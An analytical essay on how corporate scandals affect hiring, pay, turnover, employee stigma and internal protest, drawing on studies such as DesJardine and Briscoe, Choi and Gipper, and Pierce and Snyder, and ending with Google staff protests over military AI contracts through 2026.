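Average pay is also a poor way to detect a premium for new recruits. Suppose a firm has to pay everyone it hires after a scandal 10% more, and a year later those hires make up a tenth of its staff. Average pay is then only 1% higher, which would be hard to detect in most of these studies. Starting offers to similar candidates before and after a scandal would be much better evidence, but none of these studies includes them. For now, the evidence that a scandal forces a typical firm to raise pay is weak. A premium is more plausible for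 scarce specialists, but the best direct evidence for them is the early Glassdoor result.

### Who takes the job

A firm can pay only a small premium because of sorting, in which people who mind its conduct work elsewhere and those who don't mind work there. In the example with 1,000 qualified workers, the average person would want $50,000 extra to join, but the 50 people the firm hires would have wanted only $2,500 on average.

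Schneider and colleagues found that people who had lied for money were more likely than others to end up in dishonest work. Before the experiment's labor market opened, participants played a game in which they could earn more by lying about a die roll, at the risk of costing another person and UNICEF money. About 27% lied for gain at least once. In the markets for dishonest advice, these people had work 76% of the time, compared with 50% for everyone else. In the markets for honest advice, both groups had work about 83% of the time. About a fifth of the people who hadn't lied for gain never offered to give dishonest advice, though they could have asked for up to 50 francs. In a separate survey, the people who had lied for gain were more willing to work for real firms and industries that others considered immoral.

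Sorting could make a firm's conduct worse, because the people who would have objected to the next abuse work elsewhere. The next scandal could also cost the firm less if it replaces the people who leave with people who mind less. On the other hand, someone who disapproves of a firm might join it to limit the harm. If somebody will do the job anyway, it may be better for a conscientious person to do it.

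The researchers' second experiment tested whether people act on that reasoning. The job was to pass on a false statement about gun deaths and to move donations from Everytown, a gun-safety group, to the National Rifle Association. The computer filled any job that nobody wanted, so refusing prevented no harm, but a worker who took the job could reduce the harm by giving up 0.20 francs to move less money. The participants who had been honest in the earlier game still tended to avoid the job. They seem to have cared more about not taking part in the harm than about reducing it.

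Yet the people who took the harmful job behaved better than the theory predicted. They gave up money to reduce the harm more often than people in a matching beneficial job gave up money to do more good. The researchers aren't sure why. They have some evidence that workers in the harmful job were more generous because it paid more, so they could better afford to be. Those workers may also have wanted to compensate for doing something wrong, or people in the beneficial job may have felt they had already done enough good. The result is only mildly reassuring, because limiting harm cost these workers 0.20 francs, while at a real firm it might mean defying a manager or missing a sales target.

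A shortage of qualified people raises pay and also limits sorting. If only 100 people are qualified for the 50 jobs, the firm has to hire half of them, and the lowest premium its staff would accept averages $25,000, ten times the average when 1,000 people are qualified. Many of them mind what the firm does and work there only because the premium makes up for it. If another scandal then doubled everyone's objections, half of the staff would want more than the current premium. With 1,000 qualified people, the firm could keep or replace them by raising the premium from $5,000 to $10,000, but with 100 it would have to raise it from $50,000 to $100,000 or let some of them leave.

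## Whether employees leave after a scandal

Leaving a job is usually harder than skipping a job posting, so employees might react less to a scandal than applicants do. But employees already have the firm's name on their résumés, which could give them a stronger reason to react.

To find out, researchers need to separate voluntary turnover from dismissals and layoffs, but most records show only that someone left.

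### Why counts of departures mislead

Scandals lead some people to leave a company as well as discouraging others from joining. *The Economic Consequences of Financial Misreporting* covers 374 restatements, in which firms corrected accounts they had already published. About 30% of the firms lost their chief executive or finance chief around the time of the announcement. Ewen (2026) reports in *CEO exits due to misconduct have doubled compared to 2024* that the number of chief executives leaving over misconduct has doubled since 2024. Such departures result from misconduct, but they are not protests against it.

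Accounting fraud also distorts the count of departures. Kedia and Philippon found in 2009 that firms hire too many people while misreporting and shed staff after getting caught. Departures would therefore rise after exposure even if no employee minded the fraud.

The stated reason for a departure doesn't reliably show whether the person chose to leave, because firms often let people resign to avoid an ugly dismissal. According to the restatement study, Quid, an analytics company, searched millions of news items and found 32,508 stories about chief executives resigning and 1,786 about firms firing them.

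Even a genuine resignation may have little to do with the scandal. UBC Magazine's *When employees leave their jobs, coworkers call it quits* describes research on roughly a million employees of a large retailer, which found that departures of all kinds, including layoffs, could lead coworkers to quit. If a firm cuts jobs after a scandal, some of the remaining staff may leave because of the cuts.

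### Departures after regulatory penalties

The best evidence on ordinary employees is *Seeking Greener Pastures*, DesJardine and Briscoe's study of job histories at 735 large American firms from 2013 to 2020, published in the Academy of Management Journal in January 2026. It examines penalties for harming people other than a firm's shareholders. Penalties worth 5% of annual revenue were associated with a "3.93 percent increase in employee turnover," according to the Tuck School of Business. The result has held up fairly well since an early version, which Briscoe presented with data on 761 companies and which found a 4.7% rise.

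The 3.93% is a relative increase. At a firm with 10,000 employees, of whom 1,500 leave in a normal year, that is about 59 more departures. An increase of 3.93 percentage points would be 393 more.

The wording supports the smaller number, and so does the researchers' estimate that replacing the extra leavers costs a representative firm up to $10 million. If replacing someone costs a year's salary, a common rule of thumb, and the average salary is $70,000, then $10 million pays for about 143 replacements. If those 143 people are a 3.93% increase in departures, the firm normally loses about 3,600 people a year, which is reasonable for a company with 24,000 employees and annual turnover of 15%. If they are 3.93% of the whole workforce, the firm has only about 3,600 employees, which is small for a firm in a sample of the country's largest public companies.

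An effect this small is easy to confuse with other departures, such as layoffs. If the firm with 10,000 employees laid off 2% of them, it would lose 200 people, more than three times the 59. So it matters a great deal how the researchers knew that people had left by choice.

Briscoe and DesJardine inferred why employees left. LinkedIn profiles show when people changed jobs and where they went, but rarely whether they quit or were forced out. In *Talent loss adds hidden cost to corporate misconduct*, Briscoe acknowledges that departures alone don't reveal motives. He and DesJardine concluded that neither weaker finances nor worse working conditions explained the departures. They also pointed out that leavers moved to firms with cleaner records, and that Glassdoor ratings of company culture and values fell as departures rose.

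Lower ratings after a scandal are weaker evidence that employees object to it than they seem, because layoffs lower ratings by a similar amount. Martin (2025), in *Layoffs Cast a Long Shadow*, found that layoffs lower a company's Glassdoor rating by 0.13 stars, and by 0.16 among current employees, who kept their jobs. The 2019 Glassdoor study of scandals found a drop of 0.145 stars. A firm that cut jobs after a penalty could therefore get worse ratings and lose more people even if no one objected to what it had done.

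Where leavers go next is more informative, though their moves to firms with better records could be partly due to chance. A firm that has just paid an enormous penalty has a worse record than most of its rivals, so even people who chose their next employer at random would usually move to a firm with a better one. It would be better to compare the leavers' destinations with the firms that employees moved to before the penalty.

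Other research supports the idea that where employees go can indicate why they left. *When Does Corporate Social Responsibility Reduce Employee Turnover?* found that lawyers at more socially responsible firms were moderately less likely to leave for start-up law firms or new occupations, moves people often make to find more meaningful work. Many of the extra departures in DesJardine and Briscoe's data were probably voluntary too, but the share is unknown.

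Departures rose at all levels of seniority, education and income, whereas in the click data highly educated job seekers reacted most. This is less of a threat to firms than losing mainly senior staff, because most of the people leaving will come from the lower and middle ranks, where firms usually find replacements more easily.

Turnover rose by more than 10% when a firm committed a new kind of violation or when its violations spread across more states. This may be because employees learn little from another fine of a familiar kind. People who minded the first one may have left already, and people who joined later could have known about it. If so, a firm that keeps breaking the same rule may lose fewer people each time.

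Most firms never face penalties of 5% of revenue. Wells Fargo's $185 million in fines in 2016 fell far short of that share, because the bank's revenue was many times $3.7 billion. If the effect shrinks in proportion, a penalty of 0.5% of revenue would lead to about six extra departures at the firm with 10,000 employees. But the fine is only a rough measure of how much a scandal shocks people. Wells Fargo's scandal got a lot of news coverage even though the fines were small for a bank of its size.

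### Replacement costs beside the fine

Briscoe argues that managers who dismiss fines as a cost of doing business overlook the significant added cost of losing staff. But that cost looks small next to the fine at the company with 24,000 employees. If its revenue were $300,000 per employee, or $7.2 billion in total, penalties of 5% of revenue would be $360 million, and $10 million in replacement costs would add less than 3% to that. The two amounts would be equal only at a firm with revenue of $200 million, which could hardly afford 24,000 employees.

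The rule of thumb may be too low. The restatement study cites an estimate from the Society for Human Resource Management, a professional body, that replacing an employee costs about 150% of base salary. That would raise the total to $15 million, or about 4% of the penalties. Neither figure fully counts the knowledge lost when people leave. Still, for the total to match the penalties, each of the 143 leavers would have to cost the firm about 36 years' salary. A few people are worth that much to their employers, but the average across a group drawn from all levels of a large company is not that high.

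A firm that can absorb a $360 million fine without changing its conduct is unlikely to change it over another $10 million. Departures could matter more where the conduct is legal or the regulator is weak, because there may be no large fine to compare them with. DesJardine and Briscoe studied only misconduct that regulators had punished, so their data can't show how many people leave in such cases.

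### Turnover after accounting restatements

The rise in turnover after restatements looks much larger. *The Economic Consequences of Financial Misreporting* had no job histories, so it estimated turnover from stock options. Employees who quit generally forfeit the options they haven't yet earned the right to use, along with any that are worthless at the current share price. The paper therefore divided the number of options that employees lost in a year, through forfeiture, cancellation or expiry, by the number that non-executives held at the start of the year.

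This rate averaged 11.5% in the three years before the misreporting began, 13.5% during it and 16.3% in the year following the announcement year. Adjusted for factors such as the firm's size, growth and performance, the rise from the first period to the last was 3.4 percentage points, or about 30% of the original rate.

The 30% isn't directly comparable with DesJardine and Briscoe's 3.93%, which applies to a penalty of a particular size. Options are also an indirect measure of departures. They leave out employees who hold none. A fall in the share price also makes more options worthless, and each person who leaves may then forfeit more of them, so the measured rate could rise even if no more people left. The researchers checked for this and found that their result did not depend on the share price.

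They also tested whether layoffs explained the rise. If so, it should have been larger in states where firing people is cheap, in industries with weak unions and at firms that were restructuring. None of the three comparisons showed this. That is some evidence against layoffs, but each comparison divides a sample of only 374 restatements, so it could easily miss a moderate difference. The true rise in voluntary departures may well be smaller than 30%.

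Part of the rise may also reflect fear for the firm's future rather than disapproval. The rise was somewhat larger when the misstatement was a fraud or had drawn an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, though the statistical evidence for this is weak. This difference would fit either explanation, because fraud is both more offensive than an honest mistake and more dangerous to the firm.

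Some employees seem to have left before the misreporting became public, so they can't have been responding to a scandal. The option measure was already 1.3 percentage points higher during the misreporting, though this difference is only marginally significant. The difference was clear only at older firms, whose employees had probably been there longer and knew more. Those who left may have noticed that the accounts were wrong, or just that the business was struggling, which is a common reason for misreporting.

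### What employees' ratings add

Employees' opinions follow a similar pattern. Zhou and Makridis compared Glassdoor ratings from 2008 to 2016 with the dates on which the Securities and Exchange Commission announced action over companies' accounts. Overall ratings fell by 0.32 standard deviations after the announcement. They had already been 0.20 standard deviations lower during the years of misconduct. That earlier drop was mainly among older employees, those in the headquarters' home state and those likely to be managers, while the drop after the announcement was larger among people who had joined more recently.

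The early drop suggests that some insiders knew or at least sensed that something was wrong. Adding employees' ratings to a statistical model that predicts misconduct raised the share of guilty firms it placed in the highest-risk quarter from 61.54% to 84.62%. Those percentages match 8 and 11 out of 13, so the test may have included very few guilty firms.

Ratings of career opportunities, pay and leadership fell the most, whereas ratings of career opportunities held up in the Glassdoor study that left out accounting fraud. Employees seem to worry more about their own prospects after a financial scandal than after other scandals, which may help explain why turnover rises so much after restatements.

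However, employees give up nothing by rating an employer badly or telling a researcher they might quit. Ivey Business School's *Corporate greenwashing can lead to employee retention issues* (2023) describes a survey of people with training in environmental science or sustainability. Respondents whose employers exaggerated their environmental record were more likely to see those employers as hypocritical, and some who did were more inclined to leave. The survey did not measure whether they left.

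### When misconduct keeps people

In some businesses, customers want the firm to break the rules. In *Unethical Demand and Employee Turnover*, Pierce and Snyder (2015) studied private garages that tested car emissions in a large northern US state. Drivers wanted their old cars to pass, and so did the garages, because old cars need repairs and a driver whose car fails may buy a new one. The extra pollution from cars that should have failed harmed strangers. Earlier research had estimated that more than half of the cars at risk of failing passed through fraud.

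The researchers used records of more than 6 million tests from 2001 to 2004 to follow inspectors who moved between garages. They found 241 moves in which both the inspector and the new garage had already done at least 500 tests. They called inspectors and garages lenient if their earlier pass rates were above the median, and strict otherwise. The table shows the average number of days inspectors stayed at the new garage.

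| | Strict inspector | Lenient inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Strict garage | 208 | 252 |
| Lenient garage | 239 | 334 |

Inspectors at lenient garages were about 37% less likely to leave at any given time than those at strict garages, after adjustments for the age and mileage of the cars, among other things. Inspectors who were themselves lenient were about 34% less likely to leave than strict ones.

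Strict inspectors at strict garages had the shortest stays of any pairing. Strict inspectors stayed 31 days longer at lenient garages, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that they left lenient garages sooner. If people mainly left because their ethics clashed with their employer's, strict inspectors should have stayed longest at strict garages.

Even so, honest people may mind working for a dishonest garage. The records don't distinguish resignations from dismissals, and strict garages may have lost customers and cut staff. Pierce and Snyder also couldn't observe inspectors who turned down jobs at lenient garages. In larger samples, inspectors were more likely to join garages whose leniency matched their own, so the strict inspectors who did join a lenient garage may have been those who minded least.

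Misconduct is most likely to help a business keep its staff when it makes the business prosper, because employees then have more job security and perhaps higher pay. Staff are also more likely to stay when they deal directly with the person who benefits and the victims are far away. A car inspector who passes an old car, for example, gets thanks from the driver instead of an argument. At Wells Fargo the victims were the bank's own customers, which fits the high turnover in its branches.

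Stock options can also give employees a reason to stay, because those who quit early forfeit many of them. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal found in 2016 that companies gave ordinary employees more options while misreporting their finances, apparently to deter whistleblowing.

None of the garages in the study had been through a scandal, which can destroy the benefits that keep employees at a firm. Pierce and Snyder cite Arthur Andersen's auditing as another example of misconduct that customers wanted, and the firm collapsed after the Enron fraud came to light. But if customers still want what the firm sells and the fine is small, employees keep most of their reasons for staying.

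## What a scandal costs the employees themselves

A clerk whose employer collapses after a fraud can lose money in two ways. First, she has no wages until she finds another job, and that job may pay less because much of what she knew about the old firm is useless there. She would have lost this money even if the firm had failed without fraud. Second, the stigma of the fraud may lead employers who see the firm's name on her résumé to turn her down or offer her less.

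Neither loss is by itself a labor-market sanction, because the firm doesn't bear it. If the clerk's next employer pays her less because of the scandal, for example, that employer keeps the savings. These losses hurt the old firm only if they change what its employees and recruits do.

Losing a job lowers people's earnings for years, even without a scandal. Hamdi, Kalda and Pal (2023), in *External Labor Market Punishment in Finance*, used records from more than 5,000 American employers and found that people laid off through no fault of their own earned 28% less than similar people who kept their jobs. Four years later they still earned 23% less. Comparing former employees of a failed firm with people in steady jobs therefore overestimates the effect of stigma.

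### Ordinary employees after accounting fraud

*Fraudulent Financial Reporting and the Consequences for Employees* (Choi and Gipper, 2019) tracks ordinary employees by linking US Census pay records to enforcement actions by the Securities and Exchange Commission. The version Walsh describes covers 362,000 people at about 150 firms between 1989 and 2008. An earlier draft, with a slightly larger sample, gives more detail. The researchers paired each firm with a firm of similar size, profitability, debt and growth in the same industry. They then compared the pay of people who had worked at the two firms before the fraud began, including those who later left.

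Many of the fraudulent firms hired heavily while they falsified their accounts. In the first year of the fraud, their headcount grew by 19%, which was 9 percentage points more than at the comparison firms. Yet their existing employees were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to leave that year. Choi and Gipper suspect that executives were replacing experienced staff with cheaper recruits, so the firms could appear to grow without their wage bills rising as fast. After the frauds ended, the firms cut staff for several years. *Fraudulent Financial Reporting and the Consequences for Employees* attributes most of the lost pay to these cuts in its revised abstract.

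The size of the loss is ambiguous. Walsh reports that employees lost an average of 50% of their cumulative earnings over the following decade, which suggests they earned half as much as their peers for ten years. The revised abstract gives the loss as "about 50% of cumulative annual wages," which could also mean half of one year's pay.

The figures in the 2019 draft fit only the second reading, a total loss of half a year's pay. The draft covers up to nine years, three during the fraud and six afterward. Pay was about 9% lower on average, which over nine years adds up to 81% of one year's pay. In a stricter test, which matched individual employees by age, education, experience, sex and earlier pay, the average loss was 3.7%, or about a third of a year's pay in total. Half a year's pay lies between these two estimates. Losing half of all earnings would mean losing 50% a year on average, and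 even employees of firms that went bankrupt lost far less than that. The average employee in the fraud sample earned about $73,000, so the loss is probably around $36,500, not $365,000.

The true loss may be somewhat larger. The data exclude people with no recorded wages instead of counting them as earning nothing, so the estimates miss some of the earnings lost to long unemployment.

The table shows how the loss varied in the 2019 draft. Each range covers several years, mostly after the fraud had ended.

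| Employees | Pay compared with similar employees elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Firm went bankrupt within three years | 17% to 27% lower |
| Firm did not go bankrupt | 6% to 12% lower |
| Few local employers in the industry | At least 13% lower in most years |
| Many local employers in the industry | 6% to 9% lower, mostly not statistically clear |
| Lower-paid 90% | 8% to 13% lower |
| Highest-paid 10% | No clear loss |

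Most of this loss seems to come from losing a job. WorldCom had its headquarters in Clinton, Mississippi, where few other telecommunications companies could hire thousands of people at once. Stigma might also do more harm where there are few employers, but it would hardly explain why the loss was so much greater after bankruptcies.

The finding that lower-paid employees lost most is less certain than Walsh's summary suggests. It comes from comparing people in the same industry, county and year, and few counties have many highly paid people in one industry. When Choi and Gipper compared people across a whole industry, the highest-paid 10% lost 16.4% on average. Highly paid people may also have been more likely to move to states the data didn't cover. Still, the lower-paid employees clearly lost money, although few of them could have had any part in the fraud.

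Employees who left in the first year of the fraud, before the public knew about it, might show the effect of stigma separately from that of the later layoffs, which didn't affect them directly. After the fraud ended, they still earned less than people who had left the comparison firms at the same time, perhaps because new employers thought less of them once the news broke. But in some of the longer frauds, their pay had already fallen behind while the fraud was still going on, so they may have moved to worse jobs.

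### Stigma among people who had already left

Groysberg, Lin and Serafeim (2017), in *Does Financial Misconduct Affect the Future Compensation of Alumni Managers?*, studied stigma more directly, using a search firm's records of 2,034 executives who changed jobs. Executives who had left a firm before it committed financial misconduct, and were never implicated, earned about 4% less in their new jobs than other executives, after adjusting for earlier pay and other characteristics of the person and the job. According to Money (2018), the difference was at least $12,000 a year, which implies typical pay of around $300,000.

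The penalty was larger for people who had held senior jobs and for those in finance. InvestmentNews' *Your pay could suffer in the wake of your company's corporate scandal* puts the penalty at 10% for finance executives. This makes sense if employers wonder whether a candidate helped create the problem, since a former finance director is easier to suspect of bad accounting than a former head of marketing.

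Groysberg and colleagues concluded from interviews with executive recruiters that a firm can pay a candidate less even after checking her and finding her innocent, because rival employers don't know what the check found. If they are wary of her, she has fewer competing offers, and the firm can hire her for less than it would pay an equally good candidate. Serafeim also told Money that vetting costs extra and that employers pass this cost on to the candidate. Someone who can easily show that she left years before the misconduct may therefore be able to avoid part of the penalty.

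The 4% covers only people who got a job, so it leaves out anyone who was refused one because of their former employer. Serafeim said that some firms refused to hire anyone from Lehman Brothers, the bank that failed in 2008. The estimate is also based on executives and cases of financial misconduct, so it may not apply to a junior engineer whose employer mistreated its customers.

Evidence from Brazil covers workers of all ranks. In 2014 a new law required public bodies to list companies that they had barred from government contracts for corruption and other irregularities. In *The Employee Costs of Corporate Debarment in Public Procurement*, Szerman (2022) found that the barred workplaces lost almost half their employees on average. Their workers' earnings from formal jobs fell by 22%, almost entirely because people lost work. Those who stayed employed throughout earned about as much as before.

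Szerman also looked at people who had left these workplaces before the ban. They couldn't have lost those jobs because of the lost contracts, but their former employer's damaged reputation could still have hurt them. Their earnings fell by 12.2%, and they were 1.4 percentage points less likely to have a formal job. Szerman concludes that reputation played only a secondary role. That is probably right, but 12.2% is more than half of 22%, so the conclusion depends heavily on the 12.2% estimate being imprecise. Taken at face value, it would be a much larger stigma effect than the one Groysberg and colleagues found among executives.

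### Gains for some lower-ranked workers

Exposure may also help some employees. *Cracks of Opportunity* (Garg, 2026) studied Brazil's anti-corruption crackdown and found that pay fell substantially for senior white-collar workers, who also became more likely to leave formal employment. Blue-collar workers who stayed in formal jobs or returned to them got large, lasting raises. Garg's explanation is that corrupt firms had underpaid their lowest-ranking workers, and that exposure disrupted the arrangements that let them do so.

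The raises went to workers who kept or regained a formal job, and many jobs disappeared, so blue-collar workers may not have gained as a group. *The Real Costs of Washing Away Corruption* reports sizable falls in employment and total wages at firms investigated in the Car Wash case, the best-known part of the crackdown. If the workers who never returned to formal jobs were the least employable, the raises would overstate how well blue-collar workers did overall.

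Szerman also found some evidence that highly skilled and well-paid workers lost more, whereas in Choi and Gipper's main comparison lower-paid workers lost more. The kind of misconduct could explain the difference. A bricklayer has little to do with bribes for a building contract and can work for another company, while a manager who dealt with officials has a harder time getting hired elsewhere. When an accounting fraud ends in bankruptcy, the bricklayer loses his job along with everyone else.

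### What happens to the people responsible

People who commit the misconduct can lose much more than bystanders. *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) tracked all 2,206 people whom US authorities identified as responsible in enforcement actions from 1978 to 2006. By the end of the proceedings, 93% had lost their jobs, mostly because their firms explicitly fired them, and 28% had faced criminal charges and penalties, with jail sentences averaging 4.3 years.

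Later research suggests that perpetrators face milder consequences. In their 2018 draft, Amiram and colleagues found that firms fired only 39% of perpetrators when serious accounting misconduct came to light after 2003. Of those fired, 64% found new jobs, usually at small private companies. The draft estimated that 25.9% gained more than they lost, which the researchers raised to 32.9% in the version published in 2020.

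The 93% and 39% rates of job loss are not comparable, so they don't show a decline. Karpoff and colleagues counted everyone who had lost a job by the end of proceedings that could last years, while the 39% covers only dismissals when the news broke. The later sample also includes class action lawsuits and corrected accounts, where fraud was often only alleged or suspected, and it leaves out people under criminal investigation. Among the cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which are the most similar to the earlier ones, only three of 37 perpetrators (8.1%) came out ahead.

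The newer figures show that whether perpetrators profit from a fraud depends heavily on whether their employer fires them. In the 2018 draft, firms had fired only 7% of the perpetrators who gained financially overall. A manager who keeps her job can profit from a fraud that costs a laid-off clerk half a year's pay.

Other employers can also soften the punishment. Hamdi and colleagues compared people fired for misconduct with people laid off through no fault of their own. In most industries, those fired for misconduct went on to earn 4.4% to 8.1% less than those laid off, but in finance and insurance they earned 2.8% to 8.6% more. Even in finance and insurance, they still lost income compared with people who kept their jobs.

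The difference came from people who moved from firms with few fraud complaints to firms with many. Some financial firms may value people who have shown they will cut corners, which would be a form of sorting. These dismissals were for individual misconduct, and most of them probably never made the news, so they are weak evidence about the stigma of a famous scandal. But they suggest that a bad record harms a career less in an industry where enough employers don't mind it.

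### Leaving before the scandal

An employee who knows about misconduct before the public does can try to avoid the stigma by leaving. Suppose a manager earns $100,000 and thinks there is a 20% chance that a fraud at her firm will come out. If she is still there when it does, she will lose 10% of her pay for five years, or $50,000. If she has already left, she will lose the 4% that executives in the Harvard study lost, or $20,000 over the same period.

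Her expected loss is $10,000 if she stays and $4,000 if she leaves. Leaving saves her $6,000, so it is worth a pay cut of at most $1,200 a year over the five years. The incentive is weak, partly because the firm stays on her résumé after she leaves. It would be stronger if she thought the fraud was almost certain to come out, or if the firm was likely to collapse and leave her without a job.

She could also object privately. If she had a one-in-four chance of stopping the fraud and preventing the scandal, objecting would save her $2,500 on average, though she would risk retaliation. Exposing the fraud publicly would turn a 20% chance of losing $50,000 into a certainty. Stigma alone therefore gives her some reason to object privately but a much stronger reason to keep the fraud from the public, including by not saying why if she leaves.

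Many employees never face this choice because, as Makridis and Zhou suggest, they may learn of the misconduct only when it becomes public. Senior finance staff are among the most likely to know early, and they also face the most stigma.

### Leaving afterward

Once the scandal breaks, stigma can make it harder to leave. Let w be an employee's current pay, v what she could earn elsewhere if her employer had a clean name, s the share of that pay she loses to stigma, and m her moral wage premium. Leaving aside the trouble of moving, she leaves if

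(1 − s) × v > w − m

If an employee earns $100,000 and could earn the same elsewhere, even a slight objection is enough to make her leave when there is no stigma. With a stigma of 4%, her best outside offer falls to $96,000, and she leaves only if she is willing to give up more than $4,000 in pay. For a finance executive with the same pay and a 10% penalty, the threshold is $10,000. The scandal may make employees object more, but it also lowers their offers from other employers. Stigma could therefore be one reason why turnover rises so little after regulatory penalties, though nobody seems to have tested this.

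Groysberg and colleagues found a larger pay penalty when the misconduct was more recent, so an employee might do better to wait a few years before changing jobs. But a future employer may think worse of someone who knew about the misconduct and stayed. Their study can't show which effect is stronger, because everyone they counted as stigmatized had left before the misconduct began.

The firm would bear some of the cost of stigma if recruits foresaw the stigma and asked for more pay. A recruit who expected a 10% chance of losing 4% of her later pay would want only about 0.4% extra, or $400 a year on a salary of $100,000. People who joined the firms Choi and Gipper studied during a fraud may have earned about 8% more in their first year than other firms' recruits, but the evidence for this is weak and their pay later fell behind. They probably hadn't asked for extra pay to cover the risk of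 a scandal, because the false accounts hid that risk.

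## Protest and whistleblowing by employees

Stigma and a lack of better offers keep many employees at firms whose conduct they dislike, but they can still object. They can complain to a manager in private, sign a petition, walk out for a few hours or threaten to quit together. They can also blow the whistle, which means disclosing wrongdoing or danger to someone who might stop it, such as a regulator or a journalist.

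| Form of voice | Main cost to the firm | Main risk to the employee |
|---|---|---|
| Private objection | Managers' time | A name as a troublemaker |
| Petition | Bad press and lower morale | Managers learn who signed |
| Walkout | Lost work and more bad press | Lost pay, discipline or dismissal |
| Collective threat to quit | Losing people who are costly to replace | Having to carry out the threat |
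| Whistleblowing | Investigations, fines and lawsuits | Dismissal, legal action and a damaged career |

Managers can ignore a private objection because it does the company little harm. Objecting privately can also be risky. Jeremy, a former Wells Fargo employee, says the bank forced him out after he complained to his managers. Petitions and walkouts show leaders how many employees object, and the news coverage often hurts the company more than the lost work does.

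Most of these methods work better for people who are hard to replace. This matters less for whistleblowing, because most of the damage to the employer comes from a regulator or a court. A bank could replace a teller in a week, but her report can still lead to a $100 million fine if the regulator believes her.

### How the option to leave affects an objection

Leaders who refuse a demand risk losing the people who made it. Let C be the cost of giving in, L the loss if the objectors leave, and p the probability that they leave after a refusal. Ignoring publicity, giving in is cheaper when

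p × L > C

Suppose ten engineers object to a contract, and losing them would cost the firm $20 million. If there is a 50% chance that they would leave, keeping the contract costs the firm $10 million on average. The firm would do better to drop the contract if it earns $9 million, but not if it earns $100 million. Good offers from other employers make the engineers more likely to leave, even if they never mention the offers. Leaders who think the engineers have nowhere to go can treat the threat as a bluff.

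But employees who leave can no longer object from within. Suppose 520 of 1,000 employees would vote for a union, and 50 of those supporters quit in protest before the ballot. Support falls from 52% to 49.5%, and the union loses. If their replacements care less about the firm's conduct, the next ballot would be harder to win too. Hirschman worried that the people who care most about an organization's decline, and would object most strongly, are often the first to leave. A few resignations can make the remaining employees' threats to quit more believable, but continued resignations reduce the number of people who can make them.

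### Google in 2018

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against it and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

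The signers were about 4% of the staff of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Giving in to them cost Google little, at least in the short run. Google's cloud chief told employees that the contract was worth only $9 million, although leaked emails showed that the company hoped much more would follow. Later that year Google also stopped bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon contract. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner, a former researcher at Google's main AI unit, credits the principles for that decision, though Google said at the time that it also lacked some of the certifications the work required.

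In August 2018 The Intercept revealed Dragonfly, a Google project to build a censored search engine for China. About 1,400 employees signed a letter of protest, and a few resigned. A Google executive told the US Senate in July 2019 that the company had ended the project. Human rights groups and politicians from both parties had also criticized Dragonfly, so its end can't be attributed to employees alone.

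The biggest protest concerned Google's treatment of its own staff. In October 2018 The New York Times reported that Google had paid the Android creator Andy Rubin $90 million when he left, after finding an accusation of sexual misconduct against him credible. Rubin denied the accusation. On November 1 about 20,000 employees walked out. If each employee's time was worth $150 an hour, an hour's walkout would have cost $3 million, which Alphabet took in about every 12 minutes that year. The lost work can't have worried its leaders much, but a fifth of the staff had protested publicly, and the press covered it worldwide.

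A week later Google stopped forcing employees with harassment claims into private arbitration, and in 2019 it extended the change to other disputes with employees. It did not meet the organizers' demand for an employee seat on the board. Two organizers said managers had retaliated against them, which Google denied, and both left in 2019. US labor law protects employees who act together over working conditions, and this protection covers a protest about harassment much more clearly than one about how a customer uses the product.

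### Google after 2018

Google then made protest harder to organize. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) quotes Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, as saying that the company shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel. Google said those dismissed had disrupted work, while the organizers said some had only been standing nearby. In February 2025 Google removed the promises on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles.

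In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Under the contract, the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but legal experts told Fortune that these limits don't bind the Pentagon. By early May, about 1,000 employees, or around 0.5% of Alphabet's staff, had signed a letter of protest.

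Turner had spent months trying to prevent the deal. He sent Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, a 25-page proposal for contract terms and a review body. Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff, who never told him what they thought of it. Turner had already concluded that Google would not be swayed by losing 100 ordinary research engineers but might listen to a few prominent researchers. He put most of his hopes in Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

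About 250 colleagues signed a private petition asking Dean to fight for them, and several senior employees indicated that they would back him. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, a rival developer that had refused similar Pentagon terms, but Turner doubts that he ever threatened to leave over Google's own deal. Google signed the deal, and Turner resigned. Dean had also left by August, but no public evidence connects his departure to the contract. The episode shows that it is hard to get a star employee to threaten to leave, but not whether such a threat would have worked.

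A Google director also quit in June, complaining that management had lost its moral compass (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). The DeepMind engineer Sofia Liguori used sick leave and vacation to stop working the day after Google announced the deal, and resigned in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). The BBC spoke to several more DeepMind workers who had resigned or were about to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

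Some of those who stayed want a union. In May, DeepMind workers in the UK began a campaign for what would be the first union at a frontier AI developer (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Talks with the company went badly. A union official accused management of treating them as a box-ticking exercise, while Google said it had acted in good faith. On November 12, two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the UK body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) says that about 1,000 people in product-focused jobs would qualify for membership and that the law would require Google to respect the result.

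The inequality above suggests why the Pentagon deal went ahead when Maven had not. Laura Nolan thinks layoffs have weakened tech workers' position, which would lower p for most of them, though probably not for the leading researchers. Google may also expect to lose less when engineers leave if it thinks AI can do some of their work. C has clearly risen, because OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms and Google would have been giving up business that its rivals had taken. The Pentagon had also labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing, and Google could expect the same if it refused.

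### What a concession is worth if it lapses

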